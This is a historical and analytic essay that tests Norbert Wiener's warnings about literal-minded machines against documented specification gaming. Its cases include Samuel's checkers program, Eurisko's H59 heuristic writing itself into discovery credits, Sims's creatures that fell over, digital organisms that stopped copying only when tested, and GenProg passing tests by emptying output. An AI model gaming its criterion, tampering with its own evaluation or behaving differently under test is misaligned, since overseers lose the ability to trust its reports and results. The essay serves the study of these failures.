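# Norbert Wiener's warnings about literal-minded machines, tested against specification gaming

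## What Wiener warned of, and how the warnings can be tested

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He named the field in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*. From 1949 until his death, he also wrote for general readers about the dangers of machines that make decisions. His best-known warning is that such a machine will do what people told it to, which may differ badly from what they meant. He illustrated this with three old stories about magic: a monkey's paw that grants wishes, a sorcerer's apprentice who cannot stop a broom, and a spirit in a bottle.

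AI researchers now use the term "specification gaming" for the behaviour Wiener had in mind, in which a system satisfies the criterion its makers stated without achieving what they intended. In this report, a criterion is the formal test of success that people give a machine. Wiener had very few cases to go on. The only learning machine whose record he discussed at any length was a checkers program, and he reasoned out the rest from fables and engineering. Researchers have since documented many cases, including some involving AI agents in 2026, so his warnings can now be checked. They first have to be separated, because he made several at once and changed his position on one of them.

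Wiener entered Tufts at eleven and earned a Harvard doctorate in his teens. During the Second World War he worked on the mathematics of prediction to make anti-aircraft fire more accurate; afterwards he openly refused all military work. The historian Steve Heims recounts this in his introduction to the 1989 reprint of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), and adds that most of Wiener's scientific colleagues came to see him as an eccentric at best. Cybernetics centres on feedback, in which a device measures the result of its own action and corrects the next one. Nearly all of Wiener's worries about machines are questions about such a device: what it is steering towards, who can see how far it has got, and whether anyone can still change its course.

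### Three tales about magic

Wiener told the stories most fully in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion. *The Monkey's Paw* is a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs. A sergeant-major back from India shows an old couple a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners, and the father wishes for £200. Soon a man from the factory where their son works comes to tell them that the son has been killed in an accident there. The company accepts no responsibility but offers the parents £200. They wish for their son to come back. In the night they hear knocking, and somehow they know it is their son, but not in the flesh. Their last wish is for the ghost to go away.

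In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a sorcerer tells his lazy apprentice to fill the water barrel. The boy remembers part of a spell and uses it to make a broom fetch the water. The broom works promptly and well, but when the barrel overflows, the boy can't remember the words that stop the broom, and he has almost drowned by the time the sorcerer comes home. In the remaining story, from the *Thousand and One Nights*, a fisherman breaks the seal of Solomon on a jar and releases a genie. The genie had once meant to reward his rescuer, but after ages in the jar he has resolved to kill him. The fisherman plays on the genie's vanity to get him back into the jar, then closes the lid.

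These accidents are different. The father's wish leaves out a condition so obvious that nobody would think of stating it. The apprentice asks for the right thing but has no way to stop it. The spirit acts on a plan of his own when nobody has asked him for anything, so he is not literal-minded. Wiener did not always distinguish these cases. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in the journal *Science*, he listed the fisherman's spirit among tales about literal-minded magic.

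Wiener also took the malice out of Jacobs's story. In the story, a holy man enchanted the paw to prove the folly of defying fate, so the son's death looks like a punishment. Wiener wrote in 1964 that if you ask for £200 and do not mention your son, you will get £200 "whether your son lives or dies". A machine can behave this way without ill will, simply because its criterion leaves out the son.

### The warning from 1949 to 1964

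The earliest version went unpublished for more than sixty years. In 1949 Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of *The New York Times*, invited Wiener to describe what "the ultimate machine age" was likely to be. Markel disliked the first draft, and Wiener rewrote it. The newspaper then asked for the first draft again, to combine the two, and Wiener, who was travelling in Mexico, gave up on the piece. *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) recounts how the typescript lay in the MIT archives until December 2012, when a scholar working on the philosopher Karl Popper came across it. The *Times* printed excerpts the following May.

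Wiener's essay *The Machine Age* (1949) is mostly about factories and unemployment. Near the end of the excerpts that Markoff reproduces, however, Wiener warned that machines will do what we ask of them and "not what we ought to ask them to do", and he retold *The Monkey's Paw* to illustrate this. He saw a separate danger if people built machines that learn, because "every degree of independence we give the machine is a degree of possible defiance". He compared such machines to a genie that will not willingly go back into its bottle.

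In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener tells the stories at the end of a chapter on communication machines, after discussing chess. Claude Shannon of the Bell Telephone Laboratories had suggested that a chess-playing machine might be a first step towards one that evaluates military situations. In a December 1948 review of *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde*, the Dominican friar Père Dubarle had imagined a machine that would govern a state. Wiener answered that such a machine was far too crude to seize power by itself. He feared the people who would use it to control others, and the people who would accept its decisions without asking what principles it followed. He extended the point to government bureaus, armies and corporations, which he also counted as machines when they used human beings as cogs.

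He then divided decision machines into two types. A monkey's paw machine cannot learn, so it is "completely literal-minded". It follows whatever laws of action its makers gave it, and he warned that people should examine those laws before letting it decide anything. A djinnee machine learns and bases its decisions on what it has learned, but it need not decide as its makers would have, or in a way they would find acceptable.

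A few pages earlier in the same chapter, Wiener had introduced two terms that bear on djinnee machines. Designers can fix a feature of a learning machine's behaviour permanently, which he called *constraint*, or only make a behaviour more probable, which he called *preference*. His example was again chess. If the designers build in the rules as constraints, the machine can learn new tactics and remain a chess player. If they do not, it may change "without notice" into a machine that does a totally different task.

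This wording can be securely dated only to the revised edition of 1954. Heims writes that the second edition differs significantly from the first and lost some of its bluntness, although several chapters stayed essentially the same. The difference matters little here, because the 1949 essay already contains both the monkey's paw and the separate danger from learning machines. The book adds the two types of machine and the distinction between constraint and preference.

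Wiener's 1960 *Science* article, which grew out of a lecture he gave in Chicago on 27 December 1959, added the theme of time. A machine may work so fast that people understand what it was doing only after it has finished. Wiener drew on the sorcerer's apprentice, who might have drowned if he had had to search his master's library for the right spell. His industrial example was a bottle factory that keeps producing long after it should have stopped. He also described a machine that learns nuclear strategy from war games. If the rules for victory in the game do not match what the country really wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices the nation's survival. He concluded that before starting any machine we cannot easily interrupt, we should be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

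In the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), Wiener wrote that the social dangers he had warned of had "risen well above the horizon". He then developed *God and Golem, Inc.* from lectures at Yale and a seminar near Paris in 1962. In that book he returned to the war game, in which a machine programmed to win will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless survival is part of the definition of victory. He used the same example in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview in U.S. News & World Report that mentions none of the tales. He said there that a badly chosen criterion could produce a computer that would "win the war technically and destroy everything".

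| Text | Monkey's paw | Spirit in the bottle | Sorcerer's apprentice | Which machines are literal-minded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Machine Age*, 1949 excerpts | yes | yes | no | machines in general; learning machines may also defy us |
| *The Human Use of Human Beings*, 1954 passage | yes (for £100) | yes | no | those that cannot learn |
| *Science* article, 1960 | yes (for £200) | yes | yes | by implication, a war-game machine that learns |
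| *God and Golem, Inc.*, 1964 | yes (for £200) | yes | yes | automatic machines, learning ones in particular |
| U.S. News & World Report, 1964 | no | no | no | by implication, a machine that decides on nuclear war |

The last column shows that Wiener's view changed while his stories stayed the same. In 1954 he saw literal-mindedness as a defect of machines that cannot learn. He thought learning removed that defect but introduced a different danger, that the machine would go its own way. Ten years later he expected automatic devices, especially those that learn, to be as literal-minded as magic. His war-game machine of 1960 already fits the later view, since it learns its strategy and still delivers a worthless victory.

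Wiener did not comment on the shift in his 1964 book, *God and Golem, Inc.*, but the most likely reason is how he had come to define learning. In the book, a system learns if it adjusts how it turns incoming messages into outgoing ones so as to do better by "a certain criterion of merit". A learning machine's methods change all the time and may surprise everyone, but the criterion stays as its makers set it. Such a machine therefore pursues its goal as literally as a machine that cannot learn follows its instructions.

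That reconciles most of what he wrote, but not the chess machine of 1954, which loses its goal by drifting into a totally different task instead of pursuing the goal literally. Wiener therefore expected a learning machine to hold to its criterion and sacrifice everything else, but also thought that what the machine is actually doing could change as it learns. These two expectations can lead to opposite predictions in a given case. Both have modern counterparts, and telling them apart matters in practice because a better criterion would help with the first problem and might do nothing for the second.

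### The vocabulary of learning systems

Wiener's own account of a game-playing machine is a good way into the modern terms. In the 1964 book the machine looks at every legal move and gives each a figure of merit, a weighted sum of a few features of the position that results. In one of his illustrations the weights are 9, 4 and 4:

merit = 9 × command of the board + 4 × mobility + 4 × number of pieces

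The machine plays the move with the highest score. After a batch of games it reviews the record and changes the weights, so that positions common in games it won score higher than before. Suppose the new weights are 10 for command, 3 for mobility and 2 for pieces, and the machine has two possible moves. The first gains a unit of mobility and two pieces, and the second gains a unit of command. Under the old weights the first move scored 12 and the second 9. Under the new weights they score 7 and 10, so the machine now plays the second, although nobody has given it a new instruction.

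A system's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action. Here the policy is to take the action with the highest weighted sum. Wiener used the word in much the same way in the U.S. News & World Report interview, where he described a learning machine as one that examines the results of its policy and checks whether changing certain quantities in it would help. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network with up to billions of adjustable numbers instead of three, and no engineer has decided what any one of them represents.

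In *reinforcement learning*, the criterion takes the form of a *reward*, a number that the system receives for what it has done, such as 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one. After the system acts, the training procedure adjusts the policy slightly to make behaviour followed by higher reward more likely, and this cycle repeats, often millions of times. In most setups, the reward affects the system only through these adjustments, and the system does not read it as an instruction. A consideration that never changes the reward therefore has no influence on the adjustments, much as the monkey's paw ignores whatever the wish leaves out.

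A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants. The number of pieces a player has on the board is usually a fair proxy for a strong position, but a player can be ahead on pieces and about to lose. People use proxies because what they want is slow, expensive or impossible to measure.

*Specification gaming* becomes possible wherever a stand-in for a goal differs from the goal itself. Wiener gave an example, apparently without meaning to. To judge machine translation, he proposed having one machine translate an English text into Danish and a second translate it back, after which a person who knows English would check whether the original had survived. He called this test necessary if not sufficient. It is not sufficient because two machines that passed the English along unchanged would get a perfect result without translating anything. When the criterion is a reward in training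 or a score in a test, specification gaming is also called *reward hacking*.

Unlike the machines of Wiener's day, a present-day language model may be subject to several criteria at once, such as a reward during training, a score in a later test, and a written request from a user. Behaviour that satisfies one can violate another, so saying that a system "did what it was told" is ambiguous unless we know which criterion it satisfied.

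### Six claims and what would test them

Wiener's texts contain at least six claims that a documented case could support or contradict. A case is good evidence only if someone recorded the criterion and what its author wanted, preferably before the system did anything surprising, because afterwards it is too easy to decide that one had wanted something else all along. A collection of striking failures shows that such failures can happen, but not how often, because it doesn't count the uneventful runs.

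Wiener's central claim is that a machine satisfies the wording of its criterion and ignores every condition its makers left unstated. The £200 and the war game both illustrate this. A case supports the claim if the system scores well by its criterion but defeats its maker's purpose through an identifiable gap in that criterion. A system that merely performs badly doesn't support it, because incompetence isn't literal-mindedness. A system would count against the claim if it could score higher by exploiting a gap but didn't. Wiener accepted that failsafe devices, which steer a breakdown into some harmless form, could help against a danger people already understand, but he thought them of little use against one nobody has recognised. This can also be tested, by checking whether the behaviour stops when engineers patch a gap or returns through another one.

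Wiener made a related claim about rules. In 1964 he wrote that a game-playing machine seeks "victory according to the rules", and for a board game he took it for granted that the rules would hold. But his chess example of 1954 implies that they hold only if the designers have made them impossible to break, and that a learning machine can unlearn a rule that is merely a preference. This claim gains support if learning systems stay inside the limits that their software enforces but abandon rules they have only been trained or told to follow. It loses support if a system keeps following an unenforced rule through long training in which breaking it would have earned it more reward. Each rule has to be classified by how the designers built the system, before looking at what the system did, because the claim could never fail if any broken rule could be called a preference afterward.

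Wiener's djinnee warning is that a learning machine need not decide as its makers would have decided. On the weak reading, the machine finds moves that its makers would not have found, which any program that regularly beats its programmer establishes. The strong reading is that the machine may pursue different ends from its makers. Wiener leaned towards this reading in 1960, when he compared the machine to an educated Greek slave in a Roman household. A master wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, and Wiener argued that nobody can have both completely. Evidence for the strong reading would be a system whose makers gave it a sound criterion but which pursued something else when conditions changed. One clear case would be enough, because the claim is only that a machine "need not" decide as its makers would. That leaves open the harder question of how often such cases occur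 and whether they become more common as systems become more capable.

Wiener claimed that human correction comes too late if the machine is very fast or if nobody can inspect the result until the end. In the *Science* article he illustrated the second problem, missing information, with locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the patient's muscles work but he cannot sense their position, and so cannot stand up. An off switch does not help an operator who does not yet have a reason to press it. In 1964 Wiener added that he would hate to ride in the first trial of an automatically steered car unless it had a handle by which he could take over. The best evidence for his claim would be a timestamped record showing that the harm was complete before anyone could have known. A case in which observers noticed the fault early and stopped the machine would count against it. A case in which the people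 in charge could see what was happening and let the machine run would count neither way. Wiener had a different explanation for that, which he called gadget worship, an excessive trust in machines that spares people from having to decide.

As a remedy, Wiener proposed that a human critic teach the machine where no formal criterion exists. He had translation in mind, because he doubted that linguists would produce a complete set of rules for a good translation in any future he could predict. An expert translator would instead correct the machine's exercises as a schoolteacher does, and might choose among alternative versions of single sentences without waiting for a finished text. In time the machine might need only an occasional refresher course, though the translation office would keep a trusted linguist on its staff. Wiener thought medical diagnosis needed human judgement at least as much.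 If he was right, systems trained on human judgement should come closer to what people want than systems trained on any available formula. The strongest evidence against his proposal would be a machine that learns to please the critic instead of doing the work well. The critic's approval would then be another incomplete criterion, a possibility that Wiener's passage on translation does not address.

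The remaining claim is that machines handle vague ideas badly, so people have to spell out their purposes in full. Wiener considered the ability to handle ideas "as yet imperfectly defined" the brain's chief advantage over the computer, and he told U.S. News & World Report that computers could not compare with people on data that "haven't yet jelled". He concluded that designers would have to foresee every step of the process, whereas people ordinarily look a little way ahead and adjust. At least in the book, he limited the premise to the computers of his day. The claim is the easiest of the six to refute, because it would only take a machine that could act on a loose request in ordinary language and do what the speaker meant, unstated conditions included.

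But the claim combines two kinds of failure that a test should separate. A machine might fail because it cannot work out what people mean, or it might be able to state their purpose correctly when asked and still act against it. Wiener's advice to spell everything out remedies the first failure but may not remedy the second.

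## Samuel's checkers program and the dispute of 1960

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who studied machine learning in his spare time, wrote the checkers program that Wiener wrote about. He wrote the first version in 1952, finished one that could learn in 1955, and demonstrated it on television in February 1956. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes the program in enough detail to show what criterion Samuel gave it. He noticed a gap in the criterion and mentioned it in a footnote.

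### How the program scored a position

No computer could follow every possible game of checkers to its end, so the program looked a limited number of moves ahead, normally at least three and never more than twenty, counting each side's turn as one move. It gave a score to each position it reached. Then it worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the machine, and played the move that led to the best score. Samuel called the value this procedure gave the current position the "backed-up score".

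The score was a weighted sum of features, like the one Wiener later used as an illustration. The version that learned its own weights used sixteen adjustable terms at a time, such as control of the centre and the number of squares a side could move to. It drew these terms from a list of 38 that Samuel supplied, and replaced those that proved least useful with others from the list.

Samuel also kept the program from adjusting piece advantage, a term that compared the two sides' pieces and counted a king as worth one and a half ordinary men. He wrote that the experimenter had to fix its sign because it was "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". With the sign reversed, the program would favor moves that lost its pieces, and practice would make it better at losing them. Piece advantage is still a proxy for winning, since a player loses when he cannot move, however many pieces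 he has left. The program tested for that condition separately.

### Learning by agreeing with itself

To adjust the other weights after each move, the program needed some measure of how good they were. Samuel saw the difficulty: the only measure available was the scoring formula he was trying to improve. He got around it by using the lookahead. Even a crude formula gives a better estimate after several moves of lookahead than it does from the board as it stands, because by then some of the consequences are visible. So the program saved the score it had given the board at its previous turn and compared it with the backed-up score at its present turn:

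delta = backed-up score − saved score

If delta was positive, the formula had probably rated the earlier position too low, so the terms that had counted in the position's favour needed more weight and those that had counted against it needed less. If delta was negative, the reverse applied.

An example with two features shows how this works. Suppose piece advantage has a fixed weight of 4 and mobility advantage has an adjustable weight *w*, which starts at 1:

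score = 4 × piece advantage + *w* × mobility advantage

The pieces are level and the machine has a mobility advantage of 2, so the position scores 2. The program looks ahead and finds that it will win a man and keep a mobility advantage of 1, which scores 4 + 1 = 5. Delta is 3, and mobility had counted in the position's favour, so the program raises *w*. At *w* = 3, the two scores are 6 and 7. At *w* = 4, both are 8 and delta is zero. The program now gives mobility more weight because mobility led to winning a man, and it did not have to finish the game to make this change.

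The program actually kept a running record of how well the sign of each term's contribution matched the sign of delta, and used these correlations to set the weights, which were powers of two.

### The loophole and Samuel's guard

Samuel argued that the closer the direct score came to the backed-up score, the better the program would play. He admitted in a footnote that this argument contains "a logical fallacy", because the program might keep only terms that never change and have nothing to do with good play, such as the number of squares on the board.

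In the two-feature example, if both weights are adjustable, the program can exploit the loophole by setting them both to zero. Every position then scores zero, including those it looks ahead to, so delta is always zero and the program meets its criterion perfectly. But unless its search reaches the end of the game, it has no basis for choosing between moves, even between one that gives away a man and one that captures one.

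Samuel wrote that forcing the program to include piece advantage "prevents this". With a fixed weight of 4 on pieces, setting *w* to zero no longer makes the two scores match. In the example, the position would score 0 before the machine wins the man and 4 afterwards.

But the guard does not always prevent a constant score, because the adjustable terms can cancel the fixed one. For example, mobility could be replaced with the difference between the numbers of squares the two sides occupy. Each man occupies one square, so this difference equals piece advantage as long as there are no kings. If its weight goes to −4, a position in which the machine is one man up scores 4 − 4 = 0, and every other position also scores zero again, although the weight on piece advantage is still 4.

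Samuel's program could not have done this so neatly, because none of the features he defined in his appendix simply counts pieces. An exact cancellation would have required an unlikely combination of terms, but a partial one requires only terms that tend to rise and fall with the number of men, as mobility does. The resulting formula could be fairly self-consistent and still be a poor guide to play.

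A different part of the design probably gave more protection. During self-play, the program acted as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for the whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the program stopped the game early, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Beta won, Alpha received a black mark, and after a set number of these, usually three, the program reduced Alpha's leading weight to zero and Alpha resumed learning from there. The results of whole games therefore affected the learning, although the move-by-move criterion did not include them. If Alpha had come to score every position alike, it would soon have lost to a Beta that had kept a sensible formula.

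Samuel did not report that the program ever found the constant solution. His footnote is therefore evidence that a reasonable-looking criterion had a useless optimum, but it is not a case of specification gaming. Samuel found the flaw by thinking about the criterion, which Wiener in his warnings made sound harder than it was here.

A simpler omission did cause trouble. Two kings against one is a win from almost any position, so a program that only checks whether a move leads to a winning position will accept nearly every move. Samuel wanted the program to win, but it could meet this criterion by staying in winning positions indefinitely. He reported that several early attempts at learning failed because he had not properly allowed for this. He solved the problem by reducing a score slightly for each move of delay, so that a quick win was worth more than a slow one. The mismatch between what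 Samuel wanted and what the program checked is close to Wiener's central claim, although Samuel described the failures too briefly for anyone to tell how the program behaved.

### Whether training made the program worse

If the program's agreement with itself was an imperfect criterion, it could in principle have played worse as it learned. The best evidence is Samuel's record of the first series of 28 games between Alpha and Beta, which started with equal weights on sixteen arbitrarily chosen terms.

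| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Changes in the leading terms | Samuel's account of the play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | at least 14 | extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | at least 8 | improving steadily, still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | 8 | "tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | at least 4 | approaching a better-than-average player |

In the last seven games, Alpha lost five times to a player using weights that Alpha had produced earlier. This is weak evidence of a decline, because if the two had been evenly matched, Alpha would have won two games or fewer out of seven about 23% of the time. People's opinion of the play was also still rising. Samuel expected even successful learning to produce something like this, because once Beta has a very good set of weights, most of Alpha's changes will be for the worse.

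The instability is better documented. At least twenty different terms held the largest weight at some point. Two of them later regained the largest weight with their signs reversed, so a feature that had once counted most in a position's favor now counted most against it, or vice versa. Samuel concluded that the program was learning surprisingly fast but that the process was "quite erratic and none too stable".

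Samuel then made several changes, including a rule that Alpha had to win a majority of games before Beta copied its weights. He was worried about lucky wins, and about games in which Alpha gained an early advantage but its formula degenerated before the end. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, but he warned against a strict comparison with the earlier series. Beta was now copying Alpha less often, partly by design and partly because a programming error had disabled the copying during some of the tests. Alpha may have done better partly because its opponent was out of date.

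Samuel occasionally had to set the leading weight to zero. He explained this by comparing learning to a search for the highest peak in a landscape with many lower ones, on which the program could get stuck. The weights may instead have settled into a formula that was internally consistent but had little to do with winning. A drastic change would help in either case, so we can't tell from the program's recovery which had happened.

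Samuel's 1967 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, describes an improved way of learning from book games, combined with a new way of scoring positions. Samuel thought this combination much superior to the weighted sum. Recorded games give the program a standard to match that does not come from its own formula.

### What Wiener concluded from the program

In his *Science* article of May 1960, Wiener used the checkers program to dispute what he took to be the ordinary person's view, that a machine can produce only what has been put into it, so its makers can always interfere and change its policy. He replied that learning programs could beat their programmer after ten to twenty hours (Samuel's abstract gives eight or ten). People who had played against the programs found their tactics original, and Wiener thought that even the weights showed originality.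 He concluded that these machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

Wiener placed this in a hierarchy of policies. The lowest kind of machine uses fixed weights, and the next revises its weights in light of past games. A still higher kind might decide how much of the past is relevant, as a chess expert does when he judges that an old style of play is worth reviving. Wiener saw no foreseeable limit to this progression, and he expected designers to understand less of a machine's reasoning as it advanced. Samuel's program was on the second level. It could revise its weights and choose among features, but only from a list Samuel supplied, because he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own.

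Wiener, however, described the learning differently than Samuel did. In his account, as later in *God and Golem, Inc.*, the machine tests its weights against its record of past games. A formula that scores everything alike would fail that test because it cannot separate wins from losses, so Wiener's version does not have that loophole. Wiener was writing about the same program, but he did not use the nearly perfect example of a literal-minded criterion in Samuel's 1959 article.

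Wiener noticed that the checkers machines were clumsy at finishing off an opponent. He attributed this to their using the same strategy throughout the game, which works less well when few pieces remain and winning depends on manoeuvre. Samuel's results support the observation. After 28 games, the version that adjusted its weights still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

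### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* later that year with an article subtitled "A Refutation". He denied that a machine has a will and defended the claim Wiener had rejected, that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put into it.

The argument took place when many people were anxious about automation. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, treats Wiener's article as the symbol of a new way of thinking about people and machines. American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. Hong describes a widespread fear, as in *Frankenstein*, that people's creations would eventually destroy them. Samuel was directly answering that fear when he denied that machines have wills.

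Samuel's own program supports him as far as its goal is concerned. He chose the sign of piece advantage, and learning could not change it. Had he reversed it, the program would have played to lose. The program also showed no sign of escaping human control in the everyday sense. It listed its twelve leading terms at frequent intervals, and an operator could restore an earlier set of weights by hand. Wiener had shown that the programmer could not predict its play, which is a much weaker claim than that he could not stop it.

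Wiener was right about the means of reaching that goal. In his abstract, Samuel wrote that the correct signs and relative weights of the terms were "unknown and unspecified". After 42 games in the second series and 1,039 sets of adjustments, the largest adjustable weight, which Samuel had not chosen, belonged to a term that combined mobility with control of the centre. He could answer that he had supplied the learning rule, and that the rule and the games together determined the weights. That is true, but instructions and inputs determine what any program does, so this answer gives no reason to expect acceptable results.

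Samuel had also put faults into the program without knowing it, and they came out in the machine's behavior. In the early experiments, he saved the wrong version of a score for later comparison. The weights began to oscillate, which Samuel compared to the instability that long delays in a feedback loop cause in an electrical circuit. Cybernetics studies faults of this kind. The programming error that stopped Beta from copying Alpha was another fault he had not intended.

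Samuel's refutation does not answer Wiener's warning about the monkey's paw, because neither the paw nor Wiener's war-game machine needs a will of its own to do harm. A machine that adds no purposes of its own also adds no common sense to make up for what its criterion leaves out. Someone who accepts everything Samuel said about wills should therefore still worry about a badly chosen criterion.

Samuel's argument is stronger against the djinnee. Nothing in the checkers program suggests that it pursued an end Samuel had not given it. But he had ensured this by fixing the weight of the piece-advantage term, which made it a constraint in Wiener's sense, and letting the program learn only the other weights. The program shows that constraints can work, but it is weak evidence about a machine whose designers let it learn its goal as well.

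Wiener had come close to Samuel's position eight years before the dispute. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commented on a 1952 paper in which Wiener wrote that the dangers of the machine were not those of an independent will but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought the paper level-headed on the whole, contrasted it with the *Science* article, and called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified". In another version of the comments, he supposed that those fears would have grown greatly if Wiener had foreseen how many human tasks computers would take over. In the 1952 sentence, Wiener granted that machines have no purposes of their own but still treated their makers' oversights as a danger. The footnote about counting squares describes one such oversight, which Samuel caught in time.

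## Evolved programs and creatures that met the test and missed the point

Samuel found the loophole in his criterion by thinking about it, but many later researchers learned of theirs only from the results, after a computer had tried thousands of designs and kept whichever scored best. Most of them used evolutionary search, a method modelled on breeding. The computer generates a population of candidates, such as short programs or simulated animals, and scores each one with a formula called a fitness function. It discards the low scorers, then copies, mutates and combines the high scorers to make the next generation. Sims (1994) wrote in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* that the population should rise to higher and higher levels of fitness as this cycle repeats. Nothing in the procedure represents what the experimenter wants. Mutations are random, and one that raises the score tends to survive,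 however it does so.

In 1964 Wiener called natural selection "a kind of racial learning", meaning that a species learns over generations as an individual does over a lifetime. His definition of learning requires a criterion of merit, which nobody sets in nature but a horse breeder or a programmer writing a fitness function does. Only when someone has set the criterion can a result satisfy it and still disappoint someone. Evolutionary search is therefore a learning machine in Wiener's sense, and by his later view it should be as literal-minded as the monkey's paw.

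### A rule that took credit for other rules' work

An early case is Eurisko, a program that rewrote parts of itself. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived it in 1976 to discover new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat described how the program gave each heuristic a worth between 0 and 1000, depending on how useful it had been. The program also recorded who or what had created each concept. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, every entry named Lenat at first, but more and more named a heuristic as the program ran.

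One of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not see why it scored so well. By monitoring it carefully, he found that whenever a new conjecture received a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The program rewarded any rule on that list, although Lenat wanted rules that actually made discoveries.

He found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the system could not modify it. In Wiener's terms, he needed a constraint because the program could have unlearned a preference. Rewording the criterion would not have helped, since H59 was altering the record the program used to judge it.

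Eurisko also exploited loopholes that Lenat welcomed. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet for a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game with hundreds of pages of rules. The game's designers had concluded from a computer model that about twenty huge ships would be best. Eurisko's fleet won with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Under one rule, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko exploited this rule with ships that needed 99 people but carried 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. The organisers changed the rules, and a different Eurisko fleet won again in 1982.

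Lenat called these discoveries "unrealistic loopholes" and was content with them, because he wanted to win a tournament and had no interest in advancing naval science. The designers had meant the rules to represent a plausible battle, so for them the same fleet was a case of specification gaming. Lenat also reviewed the program's output after about every twelve hours of running time, removed heuristics he thought invalid, and claimed 60% of the credit for the win.

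### Creatures that fell over

Karl Sims evolved simulated animals made of connected blocks, with simple neural networks driving their joints. His video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994) describes populations of several hundred, which the computer tested on tasks such as swimming or moving over land. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that when Sims first tried to evolve movement on land, the fitness function measured a creature's average ground velocity over a life of ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them turning somersaults to travel further.

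A rough calculation shows why this worked. If a pole ten metres tall topples, its centre moves about five metres sideways, which averages half a metre per second over ten seconds. A pole twice as tall averages twice the speed, and height carried no penalty. Growing taller is also a much simpler change than evolving legs and the coordination to use them. Sims had to let each creature settle at the start of the simulation before its movement counted.

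This is an almost pure example of the unstated condition in Wiener's central claim. Sims wanted the creatures to move under their own power, but the formula did not require it. The case also shows that a single repair can be enough. In Peter Krcah's attempt to evolve jumping creatures, however, a repair opened a new gap. Krcah first measured the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most creatures jumped, but a few were tall towers that stood still. He then measured how far the block that had started lowest got from the ground. Some scores rose nearly tenfold, and those creatures were again extremely tall. Each was a long pole with a heavy head. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The scores looked like a great success, so Krcah could only discover the problem by watching the creatures.

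### Organisms that stopped copying during the test

Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves inside a computer and sometimes mutate. Programs that copy themselves faster become more common, so researchers need no formula to rank them. This is closer to the natural selection Wiener was describing. An organism could also gain speed by performing certain tasks on the inputs it received.

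Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, separately from how they evolve to copy faster. According to Lehman and colleagues, he made the system pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. If the mutant copied faster than its parent, the system deleted it. This should have kept copying rates from rising, but they rose after staying level for a while.

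The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved that stopped copying when they received them. They appeared lifeless in the test and copied quickly outside it. Ofria changed the test to supply the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but rates continued to rise, because organisms now performed the speed-giving tasks only some of the time. Suppose, in the simplest case, that a mutant performs such a task with probability *p*. It passes the test with probability 1 − *p* and benefits afterwards a fraction *p* of the time, so its expected gain is proportional to

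*p* × (1 − *p*)

This is zero for a mutant that always performs the task and greatest when *p* is one half. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and, as the system ran, removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Ofria's filter removed only the fast mutants whose speed it could detect. The others remained, and none of them needed to know that it was in a test. We should expect the same result from any filter that relies on one measurement and runs for long enough on a varied population.

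Wiener added that natural selection works within the conditions that reproduction imposes on the individual, and this helps explain another result in the collection. When researchers first evolved computer programs, the programs kept growing, and much of the added code did nothing. Most mutations are harmful, but useless code makes a mutation less likely to hit an instruction that matters. If twenty instructions matter, a mutation that changes one instruction at random always damages a program of twenty instructions, but damages a program of a hundred only one time in five. Programs with more useless code therefore had more offspring that still worked. The experimenters had asked for programs that did well, but the search also favoured programs whose descendants stayed the same, which slowed further improvement. This is a mild exception to Wiener's later view of learning machines.

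### The empty list

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code and scoring each altered version by how many tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs evaluated it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked that the numbers in the output were in order, but not that they were the same numbers that had gone in. GenProg altered the program so that it always returned an empty list, which passed because it has no numbers out of order. People write such tests with human programmers in mind, who would be unlikely to submit this as a repair.

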